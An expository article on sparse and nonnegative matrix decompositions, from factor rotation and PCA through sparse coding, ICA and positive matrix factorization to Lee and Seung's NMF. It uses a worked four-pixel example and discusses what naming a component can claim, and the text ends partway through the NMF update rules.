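# Parts-based and sparse decompositions as interpretable representations of learned features

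## What it means to decompose data into components

Parts-based and sparse decompositions represent a collection of data as sums of a few recurring patterns. The data can be photographs, word counts, air samples, or the numbers a neural network computes as it processes an input. The aim is for a person to be able to name each pattern individually, such as a nose, a topic, or dust from a particular kind of rock. In a parts-based decomposition, the patterns add together and never cancel one another. In a sparse one, each data point contains only a few of the available patterns, each pattern involves only a few of the measurements, or both. Psychologists were looking for such patterns in test scores by the 1930s, and researchers now look for them inside language models.

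### The data matrix and its two factors

The starting point is a table of numbers, the data matrix X. For images, each column of X holds one image and each row holds one pixel, so the entry in row i and column j is the brightness of pixel i in image j. A decomposition approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ WH

Each column of W is a component, a fixed pattern with as many entries as an image has pixels, so a person can display it as a picture. Each column of H is a code, the list of weights for one image. If x is an image, w₁ to wₖ are the components and h₁ to hₖ are that image's weights, the formula for this one image is

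x ≈ h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₖwₖ

The full set of components is called the dictionary. The number of components, k, is called the rank, and the analyst has to choose it. Chu and Plemmons write in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and Applications* that a good choice of k is critical in practice and often depends on the problem. The usual measure of fit is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared entries of X − WH.

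Most of what follows uses a small example in which each image is a row of four pixels. A left part lights the first two pixels, (1,1,0,0), and a right part lights the last two, (0,0,1,1). The data are three images: the left part alone, the right part alone, and both together, (1,1,1,1). With the two parts as components, the codes are (1,0) for left, (0,1) for right and (1,1) for both, and the reconstruction error is zero.

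But an analyst who has only the three images doesn't know the parts and has to find W and H from X. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) expresses many well-known methods as this same minimization of error, with different constraints or penalties on the two factors.

### Principal components and prototypes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and its weights can be positive or negative. For any given rank, no other choice of W and H has a smaller squared error. On the four-pixel images, PCA without centering (without first subtracting the average image) returns the sum of the parts, (1,1,1,1), and their difference, (1,1,−1,−1). These also fit the images perfectly. The left image is half the sum plus half the difference, the right image is half the sum minus half the difference, and the image of both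 is the sum.

The sum looks like a whole image. The difference is a contrast between the two halves, and it doesn't look like an image because no pixel has a brightness of −1. PCA on photographs of faces gives similar components, called "eigenfaces", many of which resemble distorted whole faces. To see what such a component does in a particular picture, one has to work out what the other components cancel.

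Most users of PCA center the data. In this example, centering keeps the same two directions but swaps their order, because the three images differ from their average mostly in the contrast between halves. Centering has a drawback for anyone who wants to name components, because PCA may then miss a part that every image shares. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of images that all show a dog's head, so that the head contributes nothing to the variation. Centering also puts negative numbers into the table, so, as Udell and colleagues note, it makes no sense before a factorization that requires nonnegative entries.

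Vector quantization, at the other extreme, assigns each image to exactly one component, with weight 1, and gives every other component weight 0. The standard algorithm, k-means, assigns each image to the nearest component, replaces each component with the average of the images assigned to it, and repeats. Each component is therefore a prototype, a typical whole image. With two components, the lowest possible error on the four-pixel data is 1, reached by keeping the right image as one prototype and averaging left and both into the other, (1,1,½,½). Averaging right and both does equally well. With three components the error drops to zero, but only because each image becomes its own prototype. The codes then don't show that the image of both has anything in common with the other two.

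### Why fit cannot choose the components

The parts and the PCA components both reconstruct the four-pixel data exactly. That is no accident of a small example. Let T be any k-by-k matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying by T and then by T⁻¹ changes nothing, so

WH = W(TT⁻¹)H = (WT)(T⁻¹H)

The columns of WT are a new set of components, and the columns of T⁻¹H are the corresponding codes. The product is unchanged, and so is the error. In the example, the matrix T with rows (1,1) and (1,−1) turns left and right into sum and difference, but there are infinitely many other choices of T. Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models*, break the change down into elementary steps, each of which adds r times one component to another and adjusts the weights to compensate. For instance, we can add the right part to the left part and subtract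 each image's weight on left from its weight on right. The components are then "both" and "right", and all three images are unchanged.

Factor analysts call this the rotation problem, although T need not be a rotation in the geometric sense. Rohe and Zeng (2020) trace the dispute over it in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted each factor in his test data to stand for a scientifically meaningful category. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, every rotation fits equally well. The usual conclusion is that the factors then can't be interpreted, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi expressed it by asking "how on Earth can we interpret them?" if rotating them has no consequences.

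Thurstone picked the rotation with the most entries near zero. Henry Kaiser's varimax method, published in 1958, automates a version of this. For perpendicular components of unit length, it finds the rotation that maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, which favors a few large entries over many medium ones. Scaled to unit length, the four-pixel sum and difference have entries of ½ and −½, so the fourth powers add up to ½. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the left and right components and raises the total to 1, the maximum.

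Rohe and Zeng argue that this can be more than tidying up. Among distributions with independent factors, only the Gaussian is unchanged by rotation. If the real factors are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, the data have preferred axes, and under further conditions Varimax estimates them. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has such heavy tails, so the zeros Thurstone looked for were indirect evidence that these axes existed. I see no reason to treat this as a general justification, however, because the argument depends on how the data arose, and a good fit does not establish that.

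### Two ways to narrow the choice

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of W and H to be zero or more. On the four-pixel data, this forces the two components to be left and right. Any two components that fit all three images exactly must be mixtures of left and right, and the amounts in each mixture must be nonnegative because no pixel may be negative. Rebuilding the left image without subtraction then takes a component with no right part, which can only be left itself. The same goes for right. Only the order and scale of the components remain free, since doubling a component and halving its weights leaves the product unchanged. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) defines a decomposition as identifiable when it has only this freedom.

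The decomposition is no longer unique if every image mixes the two parts, as in (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2). Left and right still fit, with codes (2,1) and (1,2), but the two images can also serve as their own components, with codes (1,0) and (0,1), which are also nonnegative. Paatero and colleagues report that nonnegativity generally reduces the freedom to rotate but does not eliminate it. Whether it does eliminate it in a particular case depends on where the zeros fall in the true factors.

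Sparsity narrows the choice by counting. The table lists four pairs of components that all reconstruct left, right and both with zero error.

| Components | Code for left | Code for right | Code for both | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum, difference | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| left, right | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| left, both | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4 |
| right, both | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 |

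Choosing the components that need the fewest nonzero weights rules out the PCA answer and leaves a three-way tie. Only the left and right parts avoid negative weights, so the two rules together select them. The rules don't always select the parts, however. For the mixed images (2,2,1,1) and (1,1,2,2), using the images themselves as components takes two nonzero weights in total and using the parts takes four, so the sparsity rule favors the images.

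Sparsity matters most when the dictionary is large. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input. The three small images all lie in a plane, so a dictionary of left, right and both is already overcomplete for them. Even with this dictionary fixed, the code isn't unique. The image of both can be written as left plus right, as the third component alone, or as half of each of the three. A preference for few nonzero weights selects the third component alone. Each image then has its own component, as in vector quantization, and a large dictionary combined with a strong preference for sparsity can produce this result.

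In practice, sparse methods usually minimize the reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, rather than counting the nonzero weights. They also cap the size of the components, because otherwise they could shrink the penalty by making the components bigger and the weights smaller. PCA has an exact solution, but most of the other methods typically use an algorithm that improves H while holding W fixed, then improves W while holding H fixed, repeating until the error stops falling. Udell and colleagues warn that this may not reach the best solution, so two runs from different starting points can end with different components.

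### From data to activations

The columns of X in X ≈ WH don't have to be images. To study a trained network, researchers feed it many inputs and use the numbers that one of its layers computes for each (the activations) as the columns. A component is then a direction in the space of activations, which nobody can look at directly, so people usually judge it by the inputs on which its weight is largest. Fel and colleagues show that several methods for finding "concepts" in image networks are k-means, PCA or NMF applied to a matrix of activations, and that a sparse autoencoder, in which a small network computes the codes, fits the same form. They compared k-means, PCA and NMF on three image classifiers, with 16,000 images for each of ten classes. On one of them, ResNet50, PCA fit best, with a relative error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's components changed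 the most when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means.

### What a name claims

Someone who labels a component "left half" may be claiming that other people would give it the same name, that it matches something that produced the data, or that a network uses it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

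Agreement on the name is the easiest to check, by showing the component to people separately and comparing their labels. If a hundred viewers all call (1,1,0,0) "the left half", the claim that they agree is well supported, and it is a claim about viewers and a pattern. For components of a network, researchers often replace the viewers with an automatic score. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, caution that even random dictionaries may reach similar scores, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the method has found anything in particular.

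Suppose the four-pixel images come from a device with one lamp behind each half. Then the left part matches a cause. But a device with a single lamp behind all four pixels and two shutters, each of which blacks out one half, could produce the same three images, and the viewers would give the same answers. The causes would then be a lamp that lights the whole image and two shutters that subtract from it. To find out which device it is, someone has to open it or know something about it beforehand. Paatero and colleagues make the same point about air samples. Their simulated measurements of iron and silicon come from mixtures of soil and basalt, and a range of pairs of source profiles reproduces every sample. Without outside information, there is no basis for calling one pair best.

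A component can have an agreed name and a real cause without being used by a network. Suppose a network uses only the last two pixels to detect whether the right half is lit. Even if everyone accepts the left part's name and a real lamp produces it, removing that part from the input will never change the output. To show that a network uses a component, one has to change the component and measure the effect on the output, or estimate that effect another way. Fel and colleagues therefore treat extracting a component and estimating its importance as two steps, each with its own tests.

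## The 1990s: sparse codes for natural images

Sparse coding of images began with a question about the brain, which Horace Barlow and David Tolhurst put this way in 1992: "Why do we have edge detectors?" (quoted in Bell and Sejnowski, 1997, *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*). These detectors are nerve cells called simple cells, found in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each simple cell responds only to light in a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Light in one stripe of the patch excites the cell and light in the neighboring stripe inhibits it, so the cell fires most for an edge or bar of a particular width, position and angle.

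Barlow described an edge as a suspicious coincidence. Many pixels change brightness together along an edge, which would almost never happen if pixels varied independently. A single unit that represents the edge can replace those pixels with one number, and Barlow proposed that the cortex removes redundancy in this way until its units are as independent of one another as possible. David Field argued more specifically that a few descriptors from a large set are enough for any one natural scene, so each unit can stay inactive most of the time. By 1990, Peter Földiák had built a learning network on similar principles, in which units inhibit one another through feedback. In terms of X ≈ WH, a unit's activity is a weight, and the proposal is that each column of H should have few large entries even when W has many columns.

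### Why PCA misses edges

PCA was an obvious method to try on photographs. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* showed the 64 principal components of 8×8-pixel patches from natural scenes. But the components are waves that spread across the whole patch, and the vast majority don't resemble any known receptive field.

This is because PCA uses only the covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. An edge is a sum of waves of many wavelengths that line up where the brightness changes. The covariance captures how strong each wave is but not whether the waves line up. Shifting the waves in a photograph at random while keeping their strengths turns it into something like noise, yet Olshausen and Field got principal components from such noise that looked identical to those from photographs.

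Olshausen and Field (1996) give a second demonstration in a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. They took a picture of squiggly lines and generated new images with the same joint statistics for every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, but the new images contained no lines. When they matched the statistics of whole 3×3 blocks, short oriented strokes reappeared. Any two pixels lie on some line, so at least three are needed to distinguish a line from a coincidence.

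### Two loops that learn a dictionary

Olshausen and Field therefore replaced PCA's criterion with a cost that has two terms. For an image patch x with components w₁ to wₖ and weights h₁ to hₖ, it is

E = ‖x − (h₁w₁ + … + hₖwₖ)‖² + λ[S(h₁/σ) + … + S(hₖ/σ)]

The first term is the reconstruction error for the patch. In the second, the function S penalizes activity, σ sets the scale of the weights, and λ sets how much sparseness matters relative to accuracy. For S(h) they tried |h|, log(1 + h²) and −exp(−h²), with qualitatively similar results. All of these favor a concentrated code over a spread-out one. With the logarithm, for example, the penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1, but 1.10 for one weight of 1.41 and one of zero. A penalty on the sum of squared weights would be the same for both codes.

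The inner loop finds the code for one patch while the dictionary stays fixed. Apart from constant factors, each weight changes at the rate

wᵢ·x − [(wᵢ·w₁)h₁ + … + (wᵢ·wₖ)hₖ] − (λ/σ)S′(hᵢ/σ)

where the dot means multiplying two patterns pixel by pixel and adding up the results. A component's match to the patch pushes its weight up. Whatever the active components already account for pushes it back down, and the penalty pulls it toward zero.

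This is how the method selects among overlapping components. For example, a dictionary might contain "left" and "both", each scaled to unit length. The four-pixel image with only its left half bright matches "left" by 1.41 and "both" by 1, and the two components overlap by 0.71. A weight of 1.41 on "left" accounts for 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 of the match to "both", which is all of it, so the weight on "both" goes to zero. If we start with a weight of 1 on "both" instead, 0.71 of the match to "left" is still unexplained, so the weight on "left" keeps growing.

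An image can therefore share features with the "both" pattern and still have a weight of zero on it, because another component accounts for the image more efficiently. In their 1997 paper on overcomplete codes, Olshausen and Field pointed out that the response to an image is then no longer a simple weighted sum of its pixels, and suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had found in simple cells.

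The outer loop changes the dictionary. After coding a batch of patches, it moves each component in the direction of the average of hᵢ(x − x̂), where x̂ is the reconstruction. Each component therefore shifts toward what the reconstructions left out of the patches in which it was active. The algorithm also adjusts each component's length to keep the variances of the weights equal, then returns to the inner loop with new patches. Neither loop refers to edges, angles or positions.

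### Known components, then photographs

Olshausen and Field tested the method on three sets of artificial images whose true components they knew. The images in the first set were sums of single pixels, each with an independent random brightness that was usually small. The second set used gratings, which are striped waves that fill the whole image. The third used overlapping Gabor functions, which are small patches of stripes that fade out at the edges. Starting from a random dictionary each time, the method recovered the true components of all three sets. This is good evidence that sparse coding doesn't produce small striped patterns regardless of the data. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because the artificial images were designed to satisfy the method's assumptions and the true components of photographs are unknown.

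For the main experiment they used ten 512×512 photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to even out the strengths of coarse and fine detail, since coarse detail would otherwise dominate the squared error, and to suppress the finest detail, which contains artifacts of the pixel grid. The dictionary had 192 components for patches of 16×16 pixels, fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. They started with a random dictionary and updated it after every 100 presentations, and it became stable after about 4,000 updates.

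Almost all the learned components were small striped patterns, each with its own position, angle and stripe width. Only the coarsest ones spread over the whole image patch. Their bandwidth, the range of stripe widths a pattern responds to, averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a factor of two), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The components were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells. The paper describes these values as reasonably similar, although the components are noticeably stubbier.

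The code also became sparser. Its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a weight is, fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. Its kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and large for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails, rose from 7 to 20. The squared error was 10% of the image variance. The starting values come from a random dictionary. The inner loop pushes weights toward zero whatever the components are, so even random components had a kurtosis of 7, and only the rise from 7 to 20 can count in favor of the learned ones.

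A person can describe one of these components as "a dark-to-light edge at 45 degrees, near the lower left corner", but it isn't a part in the NMF sense. The components have negative entries, and their weights can also be negative. A negative weight turns a dark-to-light edge into a light-to-dark one. The method builds a picture of a leaf by adding components that partly cancel, and no single component looks like a leaf.

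Olshausen and Field concluded that the two objectives of preserving information and being sparse "alone are sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties" of simple-cell receptive fields. This left open whether other objectives would do as well, and a second method soon showed that another could.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each data point is a mixture of causes that vary independently. The version that Bell and Sejnowski used has as many components as pixels and reproduces each patch exactly, so x = Wh with a square matrix W. Each row of the inverse of W is a filter, a pattern whose dot product with the patch gives the weight of one component.

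Independence is a stronger requirement than the absence of correlation. Two weights are uncorrelated if there is no linear trend between them. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, so that their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing correlations alone brings back the rotation problem Thurstone faced, because once the weights are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any rotation keeps them that way. PCA is one solution, and its filters are waves across the whole patch. Another solution, which Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA, has filters that each respond to a single pixel minus its surroundings. Requiring independence selects among the rotations, provided that the causes aren't Gaussian.

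Their algorithm passes each filter's output through an S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1, and adjusts the filters to maximize the joint entropy of the resulting values. Numbers between 0 and 1 have the highest joint entropy when each is spread evenly over that range and none helps predict another. Raising the entropy thus tends to make the outputs independent, though the algorithm may fail to find an independent solution, and there may not be one.

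Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four scenes of trees, leaves and the like. Most of the filters were local and oriented, like simple cells. The filters' outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for ZCA, so the outputs were much sparser even though the stated goal was independence.

Independence and sparseness are different assumptions. If a separate coin toss decides whether each of two lamps is on, the lamps are independent but not sparse, because each is on half the time. If the lamps always flash together, in one image out of a hundred, each is sparse but they are completely dependent. Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm relies on sparseness as well as independence, because its S-shaped curve suits causes with sharply peaked, long-tailed distributions. Bell and Sejnowski suggest that the two methods agree on photographs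 because both find what are perhaps the sparsest possible outputs.

The two methods also differ in practice, since sparse coding can use an overcomplete dictionary and ignore directions in which the data hardly vary, whereas this form of ICA needs an invertible matrix. Lewicki and Sejnowski's *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* brought the methods closer by treating an overcomplete dictionary as a probabilistic model of the data.

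ICA also shows that a component can be pictured in two ways, as the pattern it adds to the image or as the filter that detects it. We can reduce the four-pixel images to two numbers, the brightness of the left half and of the right half. If the components are "left", (1,0), and "both", (1,1), the weight on "both" is the right-hand brightness, and the weight on "left" is the left-hand brightness minus the right-hand brightness. The filter for "both" therefore uses only the right half, and the filter for "left" is a contrast between the halves, so someone who saw only the filters would name the components differently.

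In Bell and Sejnowski's main run, the filters were local but the components were edges that extended across the patch. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the components became local and came in several sizes. So part of the apparent difference between the methods came from how the researchers had prepared the photographs.

### The comparison with real cells

The early papers compared averages or general appearance. *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (van Hateren and van der Schaaf, 1998) compared whole distributions. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf took 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns and ran ICA many times, typically on 120,000 patches of 18×18 pixels from about a hundred consecutive pictures. They compared the resulting filters with published measurements from macaque monkeys. They used filters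 rather than components because a filter, like a cell's receptive field, describes what is detected, whereas a component describes what it would add to a picture.

The filters and the cells had similar distributions of bandwidth, angle sensitivity, length, and length-to-width ratio. Statistical tests found no significant difference in any of the four (p-values from 0.18 to 0.68), though this does not prove that the distributions match. For length, van Hateren and van der Schaaf could compare only the shapes of the distributions, because they had to stretch the scale to fit. The preferred stripe widths clearly differed (p below 0.001). Simple cells cover a broad range of widths, while almost all the filters were close to the finest width that the pixel grid allows.

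Two of their checks matter to anyone who wants to name components. More filters were horizontal or vertical than at other angles. This excess shrank somewhat but remained after they rotated every patch by a random angle, so much of it came from the square pixel grid rather than from trees and horizons. They also found that photographs of a waterside with grass and reeds gave rather different components from photographs taken inside a wood, so the dictionary describes a particular collection of pictures and not necessarily vision or scenes in general.

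Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, made a more demanding comparison between learned filters and real receptive fields. He measured receptive fields in macaques by showing rapid sequences of gratings and working out which ones preceded each cell's firing. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements, mainly because the eyes might have moved, which left 70 cells. He fitted a Gabor function to each cell's receptive field and expressed its width and length in numbers of stripe cycles, so that position, angle and overall size no longer mattered. He did the same for filters that van Hateren and his colleagues had obtained with ICA and receptive fields that Olshausen had obtained with sparse coding.

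Both methods produced patterns with more stripes than the cells' receptive fields have. Neither produced many patterns like the blob-shaped receptive fields common in monkeys, which have hardly any preference for angle. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf had found unoriented filters in early runs, about 30% of the total, but excluded them as artifacts of the pixel grid. Including them would not have accounted for the blob-shaped receptive fields, because the filters were only a few pixels wide and responded to the finest detail, whereas cells with those receptive fields respond to coarse patterns.

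Ringach did not think his results refuted the theories. The predicted shapes depend on the choice of images, their preparation and the algorithm, and he judged it premature to reject the principle before anyone had explored these choices. He also suggested that simple cells may not serve to represent the whole image.

In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer replied by changing the definition of sparse. The earlier penalties increase with a unit's activity. Rehn and Sommer instead limited the number of active units, however strong their activity. With this stricter rule, their network learned a more varied set of shapes, including small, unoriented ones, and matched the measured cells much more closely.

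The reply keeps sparse coding viable as a possible account of V1, but it makes the account less specific. Ringach had published the mismatch five years earlier, so matching his data is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. If defining sparseness as few active units rather than low total activity changes which patterns the method finds, the patterns can't be a property of the images alone. Calling them the building blocks of natural scenes therefore relies on a particular definition of sparseness, even if several definitions lead to edges of some sort.

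### Was it the dictionary or the encoding?

By the 2000s, engineers were using sparse codes to recognize objects, and the codes did better than vector quantization. One natural explanation was that sparse coding had learned better components. Coates and Ng (2011) tested this in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*. To separate learning the dictionary from computing the code, they built dictionaries in several ways and paired each one with several encoding methods.

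Two of the dictionaries were not learned. One consisted of patches picked at random from the training images, and the other of random noise. One of the encoders was the soft threshold, which computes each weight independently as max(0, w·x − α). It measures how well the component w matches the patch x, subtracts a fixed amount α and replaces negative results with zero. A second weight does the same for the component with its sign reversed. Overlapping components don't compete, as they do in the inner loop of sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders later trained on language models often have encoders of much the same form.

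The main test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes. Each dictionary had 1,600 components for patches of 6×6 pixels, which have 108 color values each. Coates and Ng coded the patches at every position in a photograph, averaged the codes within each quarter of the photograph, and gave the averages to a linear classifier. The table shows the classifier's cross-validation accuracy, in percent, for three of the encoders.

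| Dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold | Best single component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5 | 78.5 | 70.8 |
| Learned by vector quantization | 78.7 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| Random patches | 76.6 | 78.1 | 70.1 |
| Random noise | 74.0 | 73.2 | 65.8 |

Encoding each patch with only its single best component, while keeping the sparse-coding dictionary, lowers accuracy by almost eight points. Replacing the learned dictionary with random patches, while keeping the sparse encoder, lowers it by two. On the separate test images, random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1%, compared with 78.8% when sparse coding was used both to learn the dictionary and to encode the patches. On NORB, a set of images of toys in cluttered scenes, the sparse encoder scored 95.0% with random patches and 94.1% with the dictionary learned by sparse coding.

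The encoder matters more when labels are scarce. On Caltech 101, with 30 labeled training images per class, random and learned dictionaries both reached 72.6% accuracy with the sparse encoder, but only 64.3% and 67.7%, respectively, with the soft threshold. Coates and Ng conclude that a dictionary mostly needs to cover the space of the data, so that a few components lie near any input, and that its exact patterns matter less.

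Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that the components are meaningful. A dictionary of randomly chosen patches classifies photographs about as well as one full of clean edges, yet few people would call a random patch, which may show a bit of fur against a bit of grass, a building block of images. To argue that the learned edges are the real constituents, one needs a test that random patches would fail, such as recovering known components from artificial data.

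The result doesn't show that the learned patterns are arbitrary, either. With the sparse encoder, a dictionary of random noise did worse than every dictionary drawn from the data on all three collections of images. With the soft threshold, however, it beat vector quantization on NORB and Caltech 101. Classification accuracy also doesn't measure how sparsely a dictionary can describe an image, which is what sparse coding optimizes. The dictionaries were very large, with about fifteen components for every color value in a patch. Coates and Ng expect learning to matter more with small dictionaries, where each component has to cover more of the data.

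## 1994 to 1999: nonnegative factors of pollution, faces and text

Sparse coding builds a photograph from patterns that partly cancel, because its components and weights can both be negative. In air chemistry, a negative entry would be a mistake, because a steel mill can't emit a negative amount of chromium. Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, therefore required every entry of both factors to be zero or more. Brie, Gillis and Moussaoui, in *Non-negative matrix factorization*, mention an earlier use of such a model, in an analysis of mineral data from the 1960s, but credit Paatero and Tapper with the method's current form.

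### Pollution sources as components

To find the sources of air pollution, chemists sample airborne particles and measure how much of each element every sample contains. Hopke (2021), in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, explains that the analysis relies on conservation of mass. The lead in a sample is the sum of the lead from each source, and the lead from a source is the amount of material it contributed times the fraction of that material that is lead. Writing this for every element and sample gives X ≈ WH, where X contains the measurements, each column of W is a source's chemical profile, and each column of H lists how much material each source contributed to one sample.

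A profile can't contain a negative percentage of an element, and a source can't contribute negative mass, so both factors must be nonnegative. If chemists have measured the profiles, only the contributions are unknown. In many places, though, nobody has measured the local sources or even knows what they are, so both factors must be estimated from the samples.

In Hopke's example, chemists measure lead, bromine and chromium in samples taken near a steel mill and a highway where the cars burn leaded gasoline. Lead and bromine rise and fall together because both come from the cars, while chromium varies separately because it comes from the mill. The three measurements therefore reflect two sources, and the analysis should recover the ratio of lead to bromine in the exhaust.

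The usual alternative was PCA followed by a rotation. Paatero and Tapper report that often no rotation removes all the negative entries, in which case at least one "source" is physically impossible.

### Weighting each measurement by its error

Positive matrix factorization (PMF) also takes into account that some measurements are much more precise than others. It minimizes

Q = sum over all entries of (xᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)² / σᵢⱼ²

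where σᵢⱼ is the uncertainty of that particular measurement. Missing a value by 2 units adds 4 to Q if the uncertainty is 1, but only 0.04 if the uncertainty is 10. PCA can rescale a whole row or column of the table, but it can't give every entry its own weight. Paatero and Tapper found that PMF usually fit the data better than PCA with rotation. Since PCA already minimizes the unweighted error, the advantage must come from counting precise measurements more.

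The weights also let analysts keep incomplete samples. In a scheme that Hopke describes, measured values usually have uncertainties below 50%, and values too small for the instrument to detect have uncertainties of 100% to 250%. A missing value is replaced by a typical concentration for that element, with an uncertainty of 400%. For two entries with the same value, a fitting error of a given size counts 1/64 as much at 400% uncertainty as at 50%. A "robust" mode reduces the influence of extreme values. When a fitting error exceeds four times the uncertainty, the penalty grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square.

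If the uncertainties are right, each entry should add about 1 to Q, so a good fit has a Q close to the number of entries. To help choose the number of sources, analysts compare Q with the number of entries and look for the point where adding another source stops lowering Q much. Hopke warns that the comparison is misleading when the uncertainties are wrong. He advises repeating the analysis about five times from random starting points, because several different solutions tend to appear when the number of sources is too high or too low.

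Nonnegativity doesn't always settle the rotation problem, so Paatero's program has a setting that pushes the solution toward one mixture of the components or another. Hopke says that no theory determines its value, but that the most physically interpretable profiles typically appear at the highest setting before Q rises steeply. An analyst who chooses the setting this way can't cite the profiles' plausibility as independent evidence that they are real sources. Analysts also correct results directly. In a study of Hong Kong air, sulfate appeared in almost every factor, which the analysts found implausible, so they pulled its concentration down.

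### Addition without subtraction

In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung brought nonnegative factorization to a much wider audience with a paper in *Nature* that applied it to faces and encyclopedia articles. Paatero and Tapper had used the nonnegativity constraint because masses can't be negative, while Lee and Seung argued that it would turn the components into parts.

Suppose a component shows a mouth and a pair of glasses. PCA can use it for a face without glasses because another component can subtract the glasses. If components can only be added, the glasses stay in the reconstruction, so the component is useful only for faces that have both. Separate components for the mouth and the glasses would work for every face. Pixels therefore tend to end up in the same component if they are active together across many images, and Lee and Seung expected this of pixels that belong to the same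 part.

The nonnegativity constraint also produces exact zeros in the codes. For example, a two-pixel image (1,3) can be coded with the components (1,0) and (1,1). If negative weights are allowed, the code (−2,3) fits perfectly. If they aren't, the best code is (0,2), which gives (2,2) and a squared error of 2. The first component could improve this fit only by subtracting brightness, so its weight is zero.

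Lee and Seung saw a parallel with the brain, where neurons can't fire at negative rates and synapses don't switch between exciting and inhibiting. They proposed that these limits may help the brain develop parts-based codes, but offered no measurements of neurons to support this.

Their argument doesn't determine how big a part should be, and the size depends on the rank, which is the number of components. Lee and Seung had already tried nonnegative components on 16×16-pixel images of handwritten zip code digits in *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding*. With 25 components for the digit 2, vector quantization produced blurry twos, a version of PCA produced patterns with no obvious interpretation, and the nonnegative method produced pieces that they interpreted as strokes. But as they raised the number of components, the pieces shrank to single pixels. Single pixels can be added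 up to make any image, so a dictionary can be perfectly additive without capturing anything specific to digits.

### The Poisson objective

The 1999 method treats each entry of X as a random count whose average is the corresponding entry of WH. It assumes that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period. The best factors are those that make the observed data most probable, which means maximizing

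sum over all entries of xᵢⱼ log(WH)ᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ

This is the logarithm of the probability, apart from a term that doesn't depend on W or H. An entry scores highest when (WH)ᵢⱼ equals xᵢⱼ, and otherwise falls short of its best score by

xᵢⱼ log(xᵢⱼ/(WH)ᵢⱼ) − xᵢⱼ + (WH)ᵢⱼ

The squared error is 1 both for a prediction of 1 when the count is 2 and for a prediction of 100 when the count is 101. The Poisson shortfall is 0.39 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, because a difference of 1 is more surprising when the expected count is small.

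Brie and colleagues show that different objectives correspond to different assumptions about noise. Squared error assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, while a weighted squared error like PMF's assumes Gaussian noise whose size varies. The Poisson objective suits count data, so it fits word counts more naturally than gray levels. Lee and Seung considered the choice of objective less important than nonnegativity, and reported that squared error gave similar components for faces.

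To maximize the Poisson objective, they start with positive numbers and repeatedly multiply every entry of both factors. For pixel i, image j and component a, the rules are

Wᵢₐ ← Wᵢₐ × sum over j of Hₐⱼ xᵢⱼ/(WH)ᵢⱼ

Hₐⱼ ← Hₐⱼ × sum over i of Wᵢₐ xᵢⱼ/(WH)ᵢⱼ

After applying the first rule, the algorithm divides each component by the sum of its entries. The ratio xᵢⱼ/(WH)ᵢⱼ is above 1 where the reconstruction is too faint and below 1 where it is too bright. Because a component's entries now add up to 1, the second rule multiplies its weight by an average of these ratios, in which the pixels that the component covers most strongly count most. A component that mostly covers areas where the reconstruction is too faint therefore gets a larger weight. Both rules multiply nonnegative entries by nonnegative numbers, so the entries stay nonnegative.

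### One update with squared error

The follow-up paper, *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Lee and Seung, 2000), gives similar rules for squared error:

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

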